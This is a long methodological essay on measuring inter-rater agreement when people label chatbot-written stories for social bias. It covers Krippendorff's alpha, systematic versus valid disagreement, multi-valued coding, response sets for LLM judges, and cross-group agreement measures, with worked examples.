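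A good codebook can pass on some of that experience. Most people could answer the question "Does the disabled character exist mainly to make other characters feel better about their own lives?" about Maya, and they would probably give the same answer. The best reason to demand agreement in studies of social bias may be that it forces researchers to turn what one group notices into a written test that others can apply. The test doesn't settle whether such a story stereotypes anyone, since people can agree on Maya's role in the story and still disagree about whether it matters.

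### Interchangeable raters and representative raters

Krippendorff sets several conditions for raters. They must work independently, without discussing the task with each other. They must be freely replaceable, so their qualifications must be common. Hayes and Krippendorff say raters should be "common enough to be found elsewhere". Raters must also represent the reading abilities of all the stakeholders whose actions depend on the data, and there must be enough of them to cover the stakeholders' diversity, which may take more than two.

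Each condition follows from the argument. If only a few people can apply a codebook, nobody else can check their work. And if the raters interpret text differently from the people who will act on the results, those people will misunderstand the labels.

The stakeholders in a study of social bias include developers who may retrain the model, regulators who may fine the developers, and disabled users who have to decide whether to trust the model. Krippendorff asks for raters who can read as these people do, which is not the same as asking for members of every social group. The difference is unimportant if the groups read alike, but if they don't, a panel can hardly represent disabled users' reading without including some disabled people, or at least people who have learned to read as they do.

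Raters from different social groups may not be interchangeable. Suppose every disabled rater finds the same 30 of 100 stories stereotyped, while every other rater finds only the same ten of those 30 stereotyped. Four disabled raters would have an alpha of 1, and so would four raters from the other group. A panel with two from each would have an alpha of 0.58, which is too low by content analysts' usual standards, even though it represents the stakeholders best. A team could pass the test by recruiting from one group, but it would then report with perfect reliability that either 30% or 10% of the stories were stereotyped, depending on which group it chose.

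Krippendorff's warning about people with a stake in the outcome complicates the choice of raters. He worries that they will inflate agreement, and a company's own employees would be an obvious example. But a careless reader could use the rule to exclude disabled raters from a study of how chatbots portray disabled people. Those raters have an interest in how chatbots write, which isn't the same as an interest in what the study finds. People who have never been the target of a stereotype aren't automatically neutral either.

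Artstein calls interchangeable raters an ideal that may be workable for very simple tasks, and gives an example in which it fails. Raters read phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the writer thought the condition was. Raters with medical training interpreted the phrases as meaning a higher likelihood than lay raters did. Lay raters are easier to replace, but Artstein prefers the medically trained raters' reading because doctors write these records for other doctors. There is no equally obvious reason to prefer one group's reading of a chatbot's story, since the model will write it for anyone who asks.

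Researchers can reduce disagreement by drawing raters from a narrower population, as Le Jeune and colleagues did when they recruited only in Britain. They can also train raters until they all apply the codebook alike, and document the training. Either method can produce data that others could replicate, but not a panel that represents everyone affected, because narrowing the population leaves people out and training teaches raters to set their own reading aside.

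### Systematic and random disagreement

Alpha treats the split between disabled and other raters like any other disagreement. Krippendorff observed in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) that most reliability measures don't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. He had proposed separate measures of systematic and random disagreement for numerical scores in 1970, and the 2008 paper extends them to unordered categories, for use alongside alpha. These measures are meant to help researchers improve a codebook and identify which kind of error they face if they go ahead with imperfect data.

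Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, distinguish systematic from random disagreement. Systematic disagreement arises when individuals interpret or apply the same rules differently. Random disagreement comes from unstructured slips, such as hitting the wrong key or filling in the wrong spreadsheet cell.

Numerical scores can illustrate the difference between systematic and random disagreement. For two raters, the average squared difference between their scores equals the square of their average difference plus the variance of the differences. If Owen scores every story exactly one point higher than Meg, the average squared difference is 1, the variance is zero, and all of their disagreement is systematic. If he scores half the stories one point higher than she does and the other half one point lower, the average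 squared difference is again 1, but the average difference is zero, so all of the disagreement is in the variance. The variance may still contain patterns. Owen might score every story about disability higher and every story about religion lower, and that disagreement would not be random.

Alpha can't distinguish one-sided disagreement between raters from evenly spread disagreement, because it ignores which rater gave which label. *Achieving Reliability* reproduces a table of Krippendorff's in which two raters sort 100 items into categories A, B and C. They agree on 46 items, and the other 54 are spread evenly over the six possible mismatches, nine in each. If the first rater instead chose the earlier letter in every mismatch, with 18 items in each of the three mismatches that remain, the disagreement would be completely one-sided, but alpha would still be 0.19. Kappa would rise from 0.19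 to 0.26.

The two kinds of disagreement damage a study in different ways. Suppose one model stereotypes people in 10% of its stories and another in 20%, and raters get a random fifth of their labels wrong. The researchers will measure rates of about 26% and 32%, which shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to six. They will still rank the models correctly if the sample is large enough. Now suppose both models stereotype people in 10% of their stories, but the second model's raters also flag a tenth of its harmless ones. The researchers will measure rates of about 10% and 19%, and rating more stories will only make them more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

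### Errors that a machine can learn

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta tested how the two kinds of error affect a classifier trained on human labels. They were questioning the 0.8 reliability limit, which Krippendorff had set because he observed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant below it. The limit applied only if the disagreement was random, a condition that computational linguists often forgot.

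Measuring the harm done by wrong labels requires knowing the correct ones, so Reidsma and Carletta simulated data for which they knew them. They generated 3,000 samples, each with a feature that could take five values and one of five correct labels. To imitate human raters, they made 200 corrupted versions of the labels, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and tested it on the remaining 1,000 twice, first against the corrupted labels, as a real study would have to, and then against the correct ones. They repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label.

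Random labeling errors did little harm, even when kappa was very low, because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. The network was more accurate than its test score showed, since it sometimes gave the right answer where the test label was wrong.

The result was very different when the simulated raters overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, which raised its measured accuracy because it was tested against the raters' labels. For example, if a label is correct for 17% of samples but raters apply it to 60%, a program that always gives that label will be 60% accurate against the raters' labels and 17% accurate against the correct ones. In the simulation, when the feature predicted the label very strongly, measured accuracy was too high only if kappa was below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it was too high even at values of kappa that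 researchers usually tolerate. With a weak relationship, it could be too high even when kappa was above 0.8. Using alpha instead of kappa made no marked difference.

The same could happen to an automated judge of social bias. If the people who label its training data mark a story as biased whenever it mentions a disability, the judge may learn to do the same, and it will look accurate when tested against more of their labels.

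Artstein objects that Reidsma and Carletta used synthetic errors, so they showed only that this could happen, not that it does. Artstein and Poesio reply that reliability studies are meant to test whether labels capture some observable reality, not whether a machine can learn them. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a coefficient above 0.8 makes labels safe to use. For social bias, the simulation has a more important limit. Overusing a label was an error because Reidsma and Carletta had decided what the correct labels were. When disabled raters say yes more often than others, nobody has a list of correct labels to show which group is overusing the label.

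### Looking for patterns in order to remove them

Content analysis therefore involves more than computing one coefficient. Reidsma and Carletta were following Krippendorff's own advice to look for structure in the disagreement and consider how it might affect the use of the data. He suggested comparing each rater with the others and computing reliability for each category, to find which distinctions cause disagreement.

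Reidsma and Carletta also propose taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's. The test should show, for example, if one rater tends to call rhetorical questions yes-or-no questions while the other labels them correctly. But it can't work for the simplest bias codebooks, where the only answers are yes and no. Two raters who disagree must then have given opposite answers, so each label predicts the other perfectly whether or not there is a pattern. Even with more categories, the test has to account for the fact that raters who disagree can't have chosen the same one.

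For yes-or-no labels, counting how often each rater said yes when the other said no is more useful. Owen said yes and Meg said no in three of their four mismatches. If each mismatch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than 60% of the time, so it is no evidence that Owen is more inclined to see stereotypes. A split of 300 to 100 would be very strong evidence that he is.

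Artstein recommends computing agreement for every subgroup of raters. In one study he helped run, five people judged computer-generated sentences, with an overall alpha of 0.708. Alpha for pairs of raters ranged from 0.593 to 0.801, and one rater, E, disagreed with the other four more than they disagreed among themselves. Without E, alpha rose to 0.740. Artstein notes that E was not necessarily a worse rater and that the difference called for investigation, which is more careful than dropping E and reporting the higher figure.

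Researchers usually respond to such an investigation, however, by revising the codebook. In the standard procedure Artstein describes, they write a codebook, then test and revise it until the raters agree well enough. *Achieving Reliability* teaches the same routine. It also quotes the sociologist Kathy Charmaz, who accepts that researchers' "social locations" affect how they code and thinks that a team may learn something from the differences. But she is writing about qualitative research, where a team uses disagreement to develop its ideas. In quantitative content analysis, researchers normally treat a pattern in the disagreement as a fault to correct. Baden and colleagues object that some disagreement is valid, because it recurs when the text supports more than one classification.

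The usual repair would be easy to make for the Maya story. If a team noticed that its disabled raters answered yes and most of the others answered no, it could add a rule that admiration never counts as stereotyping. If all nine raters followed the rule, alpha would go up and the story would get a unanimous no. The three disabled raters might dislike the story as much as before, but nobody could tell that from the labels.

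## Where one correct category is assumed, and which texts break the assumption

A team that keeps adding rules to its codebook until all nine raters answer no to the Maya story is acting as if the story had one correct label. Krippendorff's alpha does not depend on a correct label, because Dₒ and Dₑ are both calculated only from the labels the raters gave. Meg and Owen's alpha would still be 0.095 if an authority declared all ten of their stories stereotyped, or if both raters changed all their 1s to 0s and 0s to 1s, whereas a measure of correctness would change in either case.

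Krippendorff deliberately left the correct answer out of his account of reliability. In *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* (1992), he argued that nobody can know what a thing is like without observing it, so the accuracy with which data represent the world is "unascertainable in principle". Researchers can only check whether several observers report the same thing.

Researchers assume one correct category in three other ways. They require each rater to give a single answer, calculate agreement as if raters were interchangeable, and attribute any agreement score below 1 to error.

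### How the assumption gets in

The data matrix for alpha normally has one value in each cell, so a rater who sees two things in a story has to report only one. In his note on ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff says that codes competing to describe a passage should be mutually exclusive, like passing and failing a test. The program can't prevent people from assigning two such codes to the same passage. He calls these cases "confusions", attributes them to carelessness, indecision or unclear instructions, and considers any agreement figure computed from them unpublishable until the confusions are corrected. If a codebook offered "stereotyping" and "demeaning" as alternatives, a rater who ticked both for Maya after careful thought would have made a mistake by this standard.

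Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, since its calculation ignores who gave which label. The 1992 paper explains that this is necessary if agreement is to be interpreted as reproducibility. Ignoring rater identity is harmless in the calculation itself. But if each rater gives one label, and any qualified rater could replace any other without changing the data, then the label depends only on the item, and the item effectively has one correct category.

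The 1992 paper also describes alpha as "one minus an error". Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, divides that error among the individual pairs of labels. For two raters and unordered categories, each mismatch contributes 2/(n × Dₑ). Meg and Owen gave 20 labels (n) and their expected disagreement (Dₑ) was 0.442, so each mismatch lowers alpha by 0.226, and their four mismatches lower it from 1 to 0.095. The calculation does not require calling the 0.226 an error, and it could equally be called a mismatch's share of the difference between two readers.

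Baden and colleagues write that every available agreement coefficient assumes that valid measurement converges on exactly one classification. This fairly describes how researchers use the coefficients, but the formula itself doesn't contain that assumption. It comes from a codebook that allows only one answer and from interpreting disagreement as "error", and a researcher can change both.

### Krippendorff on texts with several readings

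Krippendorff did not believe that texts have one meaning. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) calls it "a major epistemological mistake" to assume that texts have inherent meanings. In the second edition of his textbook *Content Analysis*, also from 2004, he complains that earlier analysts treated content as contained in a message, which settled the problem of multiple interpretations "by fiat". AcaWiki's *Content analysis* page, which collects extracts from the book, includes his statement that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities.

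He still demands agreement, because he thinks multiple meanings make checking reliability more necessary. He accepts that newspaper readers can't avoid applying their own worldviews to what they read, but analysts have to explain how they reached their judgments so that critics can repeat the procedure. Even when analysts record several interpretations of a passage, he wants other people to be able to reproduce them.

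On this view, an item has a correct category only relative to a codebook, which selects one of the many questions a reader could ask. The position is coherent and works well for a question like "Does Maya do any work in the story?" It works less well for "Does this text stereotype a person because of a social group?", because two people can follow that wording faithfully and still answer different questions.

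The textbook also describes its subject as data whose physical form matters less than "what they mean to particular populations of people". If that is right, a codebook for social bias should specify the population whose interpretation counts, which the codebook in the Maya study does not do.

### Surface, pattern and reader

How far a codebook can determine the correct category depends partly on the kind of content. In *Rethinking Validity and Reliability in Content Analysis* (1999), Potter and Levine-Donnerstein distinguish manifest content, which is on the surface, from two kinds of latent content. Latent pattern content lies in a combination of cues that anyone who knows the pattern should be able to find. Raters supply much of the meaning of latent projective content from what they already know and believe.

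| Kind of content | A question about the Maya story | Likely reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Does the story mention a wheelchair? | A rater misread the story or pressed the wrong key |
| Latent pattern | Is Maya there mainly to make her colleagues feel better about their lives? | A rater missed a cue, or the codebook describes the pattern badly |
| Latent projective | Does the story demean disabled people? | Raters bring different knowledge and values to the story |

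Potter and Levine-Donnerstein argue that researchers should think about validity and reliability differently for each kind and need not always rely on standards set by experts. An answer key for the wheelchair question would be easy to write and hard to dispute, but one for the last question would mostly record how its writer interprets the text. Agreement among raters on that question would mostly show that they interpret the text in similar ways.

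Questions about social bias can concern manifest, pattern or projective content. The unequal equity split that Staab and colleagues found between male and female founders is manifest, meaning it is visible on the surface of the text. Stereotyping is close to pattern content under Corvi and colleagues' definition, which lists features that raters can look for. Demeaning remains largely projective even with a definition, because raters must decide what disempowers a group.

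Rewriting a projective question as a manifest one can make ratings more reliable but less valid, as van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) warn in *Taming our wild data*. They describe studies that identify sarcasm by looking for phrases such as "yeah right", which is easy to do consistently but is likely to miss many sarcastic remarks. In another of their examples, raters agreed perfectly on the spelling errors in children's dictations, but those errors correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.17) with how the same children spelled in their own writing. A bias study that searched for slurs and the word "inspiring" would have excellent reliability, but it would not flag the Maya story, which contains neither.

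### Three ways a text can support two answers

Baden and colleagues distinguish valid disagreement, which correctly reflects a property of the text, from systematic and random disagreement. They trace valid disagreement to ambiguity, polysemy and interchangeable codes, and argue that a study which counts it as error will underestimate the quality of its data. Their examples come mostly from politics, but it is easy to invent chatbot outputs that would produce valid disagreement for the same reasons.

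Ambiguity arises when a text gives too little information. Suppose a user asks for a one-line reference for a colleague called Daniel, and mentions that Daniel is blind and that his team lost half its budget. The model writes:

> Considering everything, Daniel ran the project remarkably well.

The sentence is praise if "everything" means the budget and condescending if it means his blindness, and the text doesn't make clear which is meant. Baden and colleagues had the same difficulty with a columnist's tweet during the 2020 US election campaign, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", which could be a prediction or an expression of doubt.

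Polysemy arises when a text carries several meanings at once. Asked for a joke about job interviews, a model might produce this:

> The interviewers told Priya, who was born in Leeds, that her English was excellent. She said theirs was coming along nicely too.

The joke repeats the assumption that someone called Priya must be foreign, while making fun of people who assume it. A rater who has to say whether the text expresses a stereotype or criticizes one has good grounds for either answer, and the joke wouldn't work without both readings. One of Baden and colleagues' cases is a video in which Palestinian protesters hold a sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948", an allusion to the last words of George Floyd, whom police murdered in Minnesota in 2020. The video clearly criticizes Israel, but it is much less clear whether raters should also record it as critical of the United States.

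Codes are interchangeable when the codebook offers two ways of recording the same meaning:

> Older staff are unlikely to pick up the new software quickly.

Suppose raters must record a trait (quick or slow) and its probability (likely or unlikely) for each sentence. Two raters who understand a sentence identically can disagree in both columns if one enters "quick, unlikely" and the other enters "slow, likely". Baden and colleagues could likewise record the politician Stacey Abrams's tweet that Trump "will likely not win" as either an unlikely victory or a likely defeat. Similarly, the two raters who object to the sentence about Maya do so for the same reason, but one files it under stereotyping and the other under demeaning.

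These sources can also combine in a single remark. The economist Paul Krugman predicted it would be "almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately". Baden and colleagues count at least five defensible ways to classify that remark on just two variables, depending on what "legitimately" rules out and whether the rater records a victory or a defeat.

### What the usual repairs cost

Researchers can nearly always force raters to agree, but Baden and colleagues argue that doing so makes the measurement less valid. One method is to count only explicit cases. In a study of online comments that alluded to conspiracy theories, this would have left only a tiny fraction of the comments, because people who allude to such theories often avoid stating them. Social bias may well pose the same problem, because a model trained not to insult people will seldom do so openly.

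Another method is to tell raters which reader's perspective to take. For conspiracy theories, that could be a paranoid reader who finds them everywhere or a mainstream reader who notices only the explicit ones. A bias codebook could tell raters to read Daniel's reference as a blind colleague would. Sighted raters might then agree very well, but their agreement would rest on a shared guess about how a blind colleague would interpret the reference, and the study would still have to test that guess.

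When codes are interchangeable, researchers usually add a tie-breaking rule. When a "not" could belong to either the outcome or its probability, Baden and colleagues assigned it to the probability. This made the ratings more consistent, but small changes of wording then produced different records of the same prediction.

Their argument fits interchangeable codes least well. They attribute multiple meaning to the text, not to vague instructions, but the sentence about older staff has only one meaning, which the codebook allows raters to record in two ways. They also don't discuss a simple fix, which is to set the difference between "quick, unlikely" and "slow, likely" to zero so that alpha no longer counts the pair as a disagreement. This won't work for Daniel's reference or the joke about Priya, where the competing answers differ in substance.

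### Telling valid disagreement from mistakes

Baden and colleagues claim that valid disagreement is replicable. If one panel divides over Daniel's reference, another should too, while both should be nearly unanimous about a plain insult. Valid disagreement can therefore be measured in principle. If knowing who the rater is helps predict a label, the raters have different habits. If knowing the text helps predict how much raters will differ, some of the disagreement comes from the text. Baden and colleagues propose estimating that part and discounting it from the observed disagreement, but they give no formula.

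The estimate requires more raters than most studies have. Baden and colleagues think that two raters per text can be useful if a smaller set of texts gets many more, and that five give a better idea of how prominent each reading is. Five is still not many for judging a single text, because even if readers overall are evenly divided over a story, five of them will all agree about one time in 16.

Recurrence also doesn't prove that both answers are right. A story with a confusing double negative might mislead 40% of readers in every panel, and they would be wrong. Someone therefore has to read the disputed texts and decide whether each answer is defensible. Baden and colleagues also recommend this, and they hope the correction will let good studies pass the conventional thresholds. But the person deciding may not be neutral, because a team whose alpha is 0.7 has a reason to find a lot of valid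 disagreement.

A third reason a split can recur is that the item is a borderline case. *Measuring the typicality of text* (Ryan, 1999) uses agreement and disagreement among coders to separate the core features of a theme from its peripheral ones in clinicians' accounts of their own illnesses. By that measure, a story that everyone labels as stereotyping would be a typical example, and one that divides the panel would be a marginal one. The Maya story, then, might have a single meaning that only partly fits the category. With one label per rater, we can't tell whether a five-to-four vote reflects a borderline case or a story that can be read in two ways.

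### Letting raters record several values

The obvious remedy is to let raters give more than one label. Krippendorff and Craggs (2016), in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*, observe that texts often have multiple interpretations while the usual procedure records one value, and they add a coefficient for sets of values to the alpha family. Krippendorff had already sketched such measures in the 1992 paper. Differences among the labels that one rater gives to an item must not count as unreliability, so what matters is the difference between one rater's set and another's. For unordered categories, he defined a difference between two sets B and C as:

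difference = 1 − 2 × |B ∩ C| / (|B| + |C|)

Here |B| and |C| are the numbers of labels in each set, and |B ∩ C| is the number that appear in both. For the Maya story it gives these values:

| One rater's labels | Another rater's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping, demeaning | Stereotyping, demeaning | 0 |
| Stereotyping, demeaning | Stereotyping | 1/3 |
| Stereotyping | Demeaning | 1 |
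| Stereotyping, demeaning | Harmless | 1 |

When every rater gives exactly one label, the difference is always 0 or 1, as in ordinary nominal alpha.

Letting raters choose more than one label can raise measured reliability substantially. Suppose two raters label 20 stories, of which ten are harmless and ten both stereotype and demean, and both raters recognize this in every story. If they must choose one label and pick at random between stereotyping and demeaning, they will disagree on about five stories, and their alpha will be about 0.61. If they can tick both, alpha will be 1, because all of the disagreement came from having to choose one label.

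The disagreement expected by chance is harder to compute when raters can choose several categories, because the calculation must include every set of categories they could have chosen. Ten categories allow 1,024 sets, including the empty one. *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data* (Drake, 2026), an R package, does this calculation and distinguishes a rater who read an item and ticked nothing from one who never rated it.

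Letting raters tick several categories has other drawbacks. A rater who ticks both "expresses a stereotype" and "criticizes a stereotype" for the joke about Priya has recorded two meanings but not the relation between them, which the joke depends on. According to Baden and colleagues, Krippendorff and Craggs concede this loss and also warn that people are far less reliable at recognizing whether a variable applies than at choosing among its values. Ticking several categories requires many more decisions about whether a variable applies. And if the categories are broad, raters may tick some of them for almost every text, which tells the researcher very little.

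Multi-valued alpha also keeps the idea of a correct answer, but expands it from one category to a set of labels. Drake's package includes a function that generates artificial data by giving each item a hidden set of labels. By default, each simulated rater has an 80% chance of detecting any label in the set and a 1% chance of adding any label outside it. If three disabled raters tick "stereotyping, demeaning" for Maya and the other six tick "harmless", the coefficient still treats the two groups as disagreeing completely.

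### Asking for every reasonable rating

Raters can also be unsure between yes and no on a single question. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, define rating indeterminacy as when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. They attribute it to missing context, as with Daniel's reference, and to incomplete definitions of what raters are judging, as with "is this biased?". Forced choice makes the rater pick one rating anyway. A study can instead ask for every rating that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. On a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are yes, no, and both.

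When raters must choose one answer, their choices don't show whether they also found the other reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters say that a story is demeaning and 40% say that it isn't. They might all be certain. Or 20% might be certain that it is demeaning while the other 80% find both answers reasonable and pick one at random, which would give the same split even though nobody thinks "demeaning" is an unreasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, researchers can recover the response sets (the answers raters find reasonable) from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to do when several ratings seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option for exactly those cases is enough.

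They then tested how much this matters when someone chooses a language model to replace human raters. They assembled 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with at least three human ratings per item. Eight commercial models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acted as judges. The researchers sampled each model ten times per item to estimate both its forced choices and its response sets.

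The people in these datasets had only made forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model their response sets. They used a single number for each task, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If β is 0.3, three in ten of the people who answered "not toxic" would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. They varied β over the range they had measured in the models. For each value, they checked which judge an agreement measure would select, and how well that judge filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated how common they were.

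The models resolved uncertain cases very differently. When they judged the fluency of summaries, β ran from about 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. Measures that compare single labels, including Krippendorff's alpha, selected worse judges even when β was small. On toxicity, forced-choice measures ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. For fluency, choosing a judge by a forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. But on one task about whether a sentence follows from another, both approaches selected the same judge.

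The best results came from comparing how often people and the model included each possible rating in their response sets. This doesn't require any two raters to give the same set. If 40% of people answer only yes, 30% only no and 30% both, then 70% accept yes and 60% accept no. Collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items, and using them to adjust the rest, worked almost as well.

The experiment gives direct evidence that models differ in how they handle uncertain items. The evidence about people is weaker, because the "true" ranking of the judges depends on the assumed β, which Guerdan and colleagues held constant across all items in a task. A study that collected response sets from people would be a better test. Even so, the advice to add a "maybe" option or to ask for every reasonable rating is easy to follow, though the second may demand more thought from raters. It also lets whoever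 uses the ratings decide how to treat uncertain items. A company could remove any story that raters could reasonably read as demeaning, while a researcher could report such stories separately.

Response sets could keep researchers from mistaking a difference in how social groups choose between acceptable answers for a disagreement about which answers are acceptable. Suppose that among both disabled raters and other raters, 20% find only yes reasonable, 20% find only no reasonable, and 60% find both reasonable. If the disabled raters who accept both choose yes three times out of four, and the other raters who accept both choose it one time in four, a forced-choice study will report 65% yes among disabled raters and 35% among the others, even though the groups agree about which readings the story allows. Guerdan and colleagues' model assumes a degree of uniformity among raters, which they acknowledge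 may not hold in practice, so it would not reveal this difference unless researchers fitted it to each group separately.

### A split that any panel would repeat

Baden and colleagues insist that valid disagreement recurs "regardless of the identity of coders". They need this condition because a split can hardly count as a property of the text if it depends on who read it. But the same condition prevents their argument from explaining the Maya panel. If the story were ambiguous in their sense, disabled raters and other raters should have divided over it in roughly the same proportions. Instead, all three disabled raters answered yes and five of the other six answered no. If disability had nothing to do with the answers, all three disabled raters would still be among the four who answered yes about one time in 21. That is unusual for one story, but it would happen repeatedly in a study of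 several hundred stories.

Baden and colleagues recommend having different identity groups rate the same texts, to see how cultural context affects the measurement. But they also maintain that content analysis must not depend on the meanings audiences take from a text, since these vary with each audience's beliefs and circumstances. If disabled raters said yes more readily to everything, that would resemble what they call coder bias. If the groups differed only over particular stories, the difference would depend on the reader and the text together, and Baden and colleagues' scheme has no category for that. To call such a difference valid, a researcher would first have to show that the groups do differ over particular stories, and then give a further argument that the difference is valid.

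## Separating group patterns from scattered disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha does not depend on who gave which label, so a researcher who wants to know whether disabled raters interpret chatbot stories differently from other people has to add that information to the analysis.

### One alpha, three kinds of disagreement

Suppose three disabled raters and three other raters each say whether ten chatbot stories stereotype someone. All six answer yes to three of the stories and no to three others. The last four stories split the panel three to three, which could happen in several ways:

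- **One-sided:** The disabled raters answer yes to all four stories, and the other raters answer no to all four.
- **Two-way:** The disabled raters answer yes to two of the four and no to the other two. The other raters give the opposite answers.
- **Mixed:** On two of the stories, two disabled raters and one other rater answer yes. On the remaining two, one disabled rater and two others answer yes.

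Alpha for the whole panel is 0.528 in all three cases because it depends on how many raters said yes to each story, not on which ones. On each of the four disputed stories, 9 of the 15 possible pairs of raters disagree, so the observed disagreement across all ten stories is 4 × 0.6 / 10, or 0.24. The panel gives 30 yeses and 30 noes, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 30 × 30 / (60 × 59), or 0.508.

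We learn more by calculating alpha for each group separately. In the one-sided and two-way cases, the raters within each group agree completely, so each group's alpha is 1. In the mixed case, on every disputed story, two of the three pairs of raters in each group disagree, and alpha is 0.484 for both groups.

### Agreement across groups

Alpha within each group still can't separate the one-sided case from the two-way case, or show how far the groups agree with each other. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, provide a coefficient for agreement between groups. They treat two groups that rate the same items as two replications of one study, and compare only pairs of raters that have one member in each group:

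cross-kappa = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

Here dₒ is the share of these pairs that disagree about the same item. dₑ is the share of pairs that differ when every label from one group is paired with every label from the other, regardless of item.

In the one-sided case, the groups disagree on four of the ten stories, so dₒ is 0.4. The disabled raters answer yes 70% of the time and the others 30%, so dₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, and cross-kappa is 0.31. In the two-way case, dₒ is still 0.4, but both groups answer yes half the time, so dₑ is 0.5 and cross-kappa is 0.20. In the mixed case, five of the nine cross-group pairs disagree on each disputed story, so dₒ is 0.222 and cross-kappa is 0.56.

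The one-sided groups disagree exactly as often as the two-way groups but score higher, because cross-kappa, like Cohen's kappa, uses each group's own rate of yes answers to estimate chance agreement. Wong and colleagues chose this baseline because a researcher who compares two populations has deliberately changed who does the rating, and shouldn't assume that both will use the categories equally often. However, this means a consistent difference between raters raises the score, which is Hayes and Krippendorff's objection to kappa. With a pooled baseline, both cases would score 0.20. A study that reports cross-kappa should therefore also report each group's rate of yes answers.

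Wong and colleagues tested the coefficient on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For sadness, agreement was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between them, so raters in one city could nearly have replaced raters in the other. For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two. A researcher who collected data in only one of those two cities would have found moderately consistent ratings of contentment and had no way to tell that raters in the other city saw it in different faces.

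Agreement between groups can also be low because raters disagree within their own group. For awe, cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-group figures. For awe this gives 0.69, which suggests that the two cities saw awe in fairly similar faces and that individual raters were inconsistent.

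### The Group Association Index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, turn the same comparison into a score for one group at a time. Their Group Association Index is the agreement within a group divided by the agreement between its members and everyone else. They calculate it with several measures of agreement, including alpha within the group and cross-kappa between groups. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. For the ten stories, the index is the same for both groups:

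| Case | Alpha, whole panel | Alpha within each group | Cross-kappa | Group Association Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.528 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Two-way | 0.528 | 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Mixed | 0.528 | 0.484 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

A high index could arise by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They keep each rater's labels together, shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculate the index many times. If the shuffled values rarely exceed the real one, the pattern is probably related to group membership. The test does not treat the labels as independent, which would be wrong because each rater judges many items and each item has many raters.

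This test can do little with a panel as small as the one in the ten-story example. There are 20 ways to label three of the six raters as disabled, and two of them reproduce the real division (one with the names swapped). Even if the two groups disagreed perfectly, 10% of shuffles would therefore match the real split. With four raters in each group, the figure would be two in 70, or about 3%. Real studies also have some noise, so they need many more raters.

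The index is also unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. For contentment, Mexico City's index relative to Kuala Lumpur would be 0.45 / −0.03, or about −13. That is far below 1, even though this is a very clear case of two groups agreeing separately. Reporting the two agreement figures along with their ratio is safer.

An index below 1 may mean that the researcher grouped the raters by the wrong characteristic. Suppose in the mixed case the same three people, two disabled raters and one other, answer yes to the first two disputed stories, and the remaining three answer yes to the other two. The panel then has two camps, each of which agrees perfectly within itself, as in the two-way case, but disability doesn't separate them. Perhaps the difference is that the members of one camp have worked in an office like Maya's.

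Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, look for such camps directly by calculating agreement between every pair of raters on the items both have labelled, then clustering raters who tend to agree. This works even when a dataset identifies raters only by anonymous numbers. However, the number of clusters is fixed in advance, so the procedure will divide raters into camps even if none exist. Anyone who wants to treat the camps as real should check that members still agree more with each other than with other raters on stories that weren't used to form the clusters.

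The index also doesn't show why a group's ratings differ from those of other raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by problems such as poor training on one rating platform. If a study recruited its disabled raters through a charity and everyone else through a crowdsourcing site with worse instructions, the index would be high for a reason unrelated to disability.

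### Breaking a rating into parts

Both the one-sided case and the two-way case produce a high index, but they support different claims about the stories. To separate them, a researcher can write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + group + group-by-item + individual rater + remainder

The overall mean is how often the whole panel answers yes, which depends heavily on which stories the researcher chose. The other parts are departures from it:

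| Part | What it captures | What it means for a claim of social bias |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Raters in general answer yes to this story more or less often than to others | It supports a claim about the story, unless all the raters share a mistaken habit |
| Group | One group answers yes more readily to every story | It can't single out any story, because it is the same for all of them |
| Group-by-item | The groups differ over this story in a way their general difference doesn't explain | It may come from something in the story that one group notices, but someone has to show what |
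| Individual rater | One person answers yes more or less readily than the rest of their group | It is a fact about that person |
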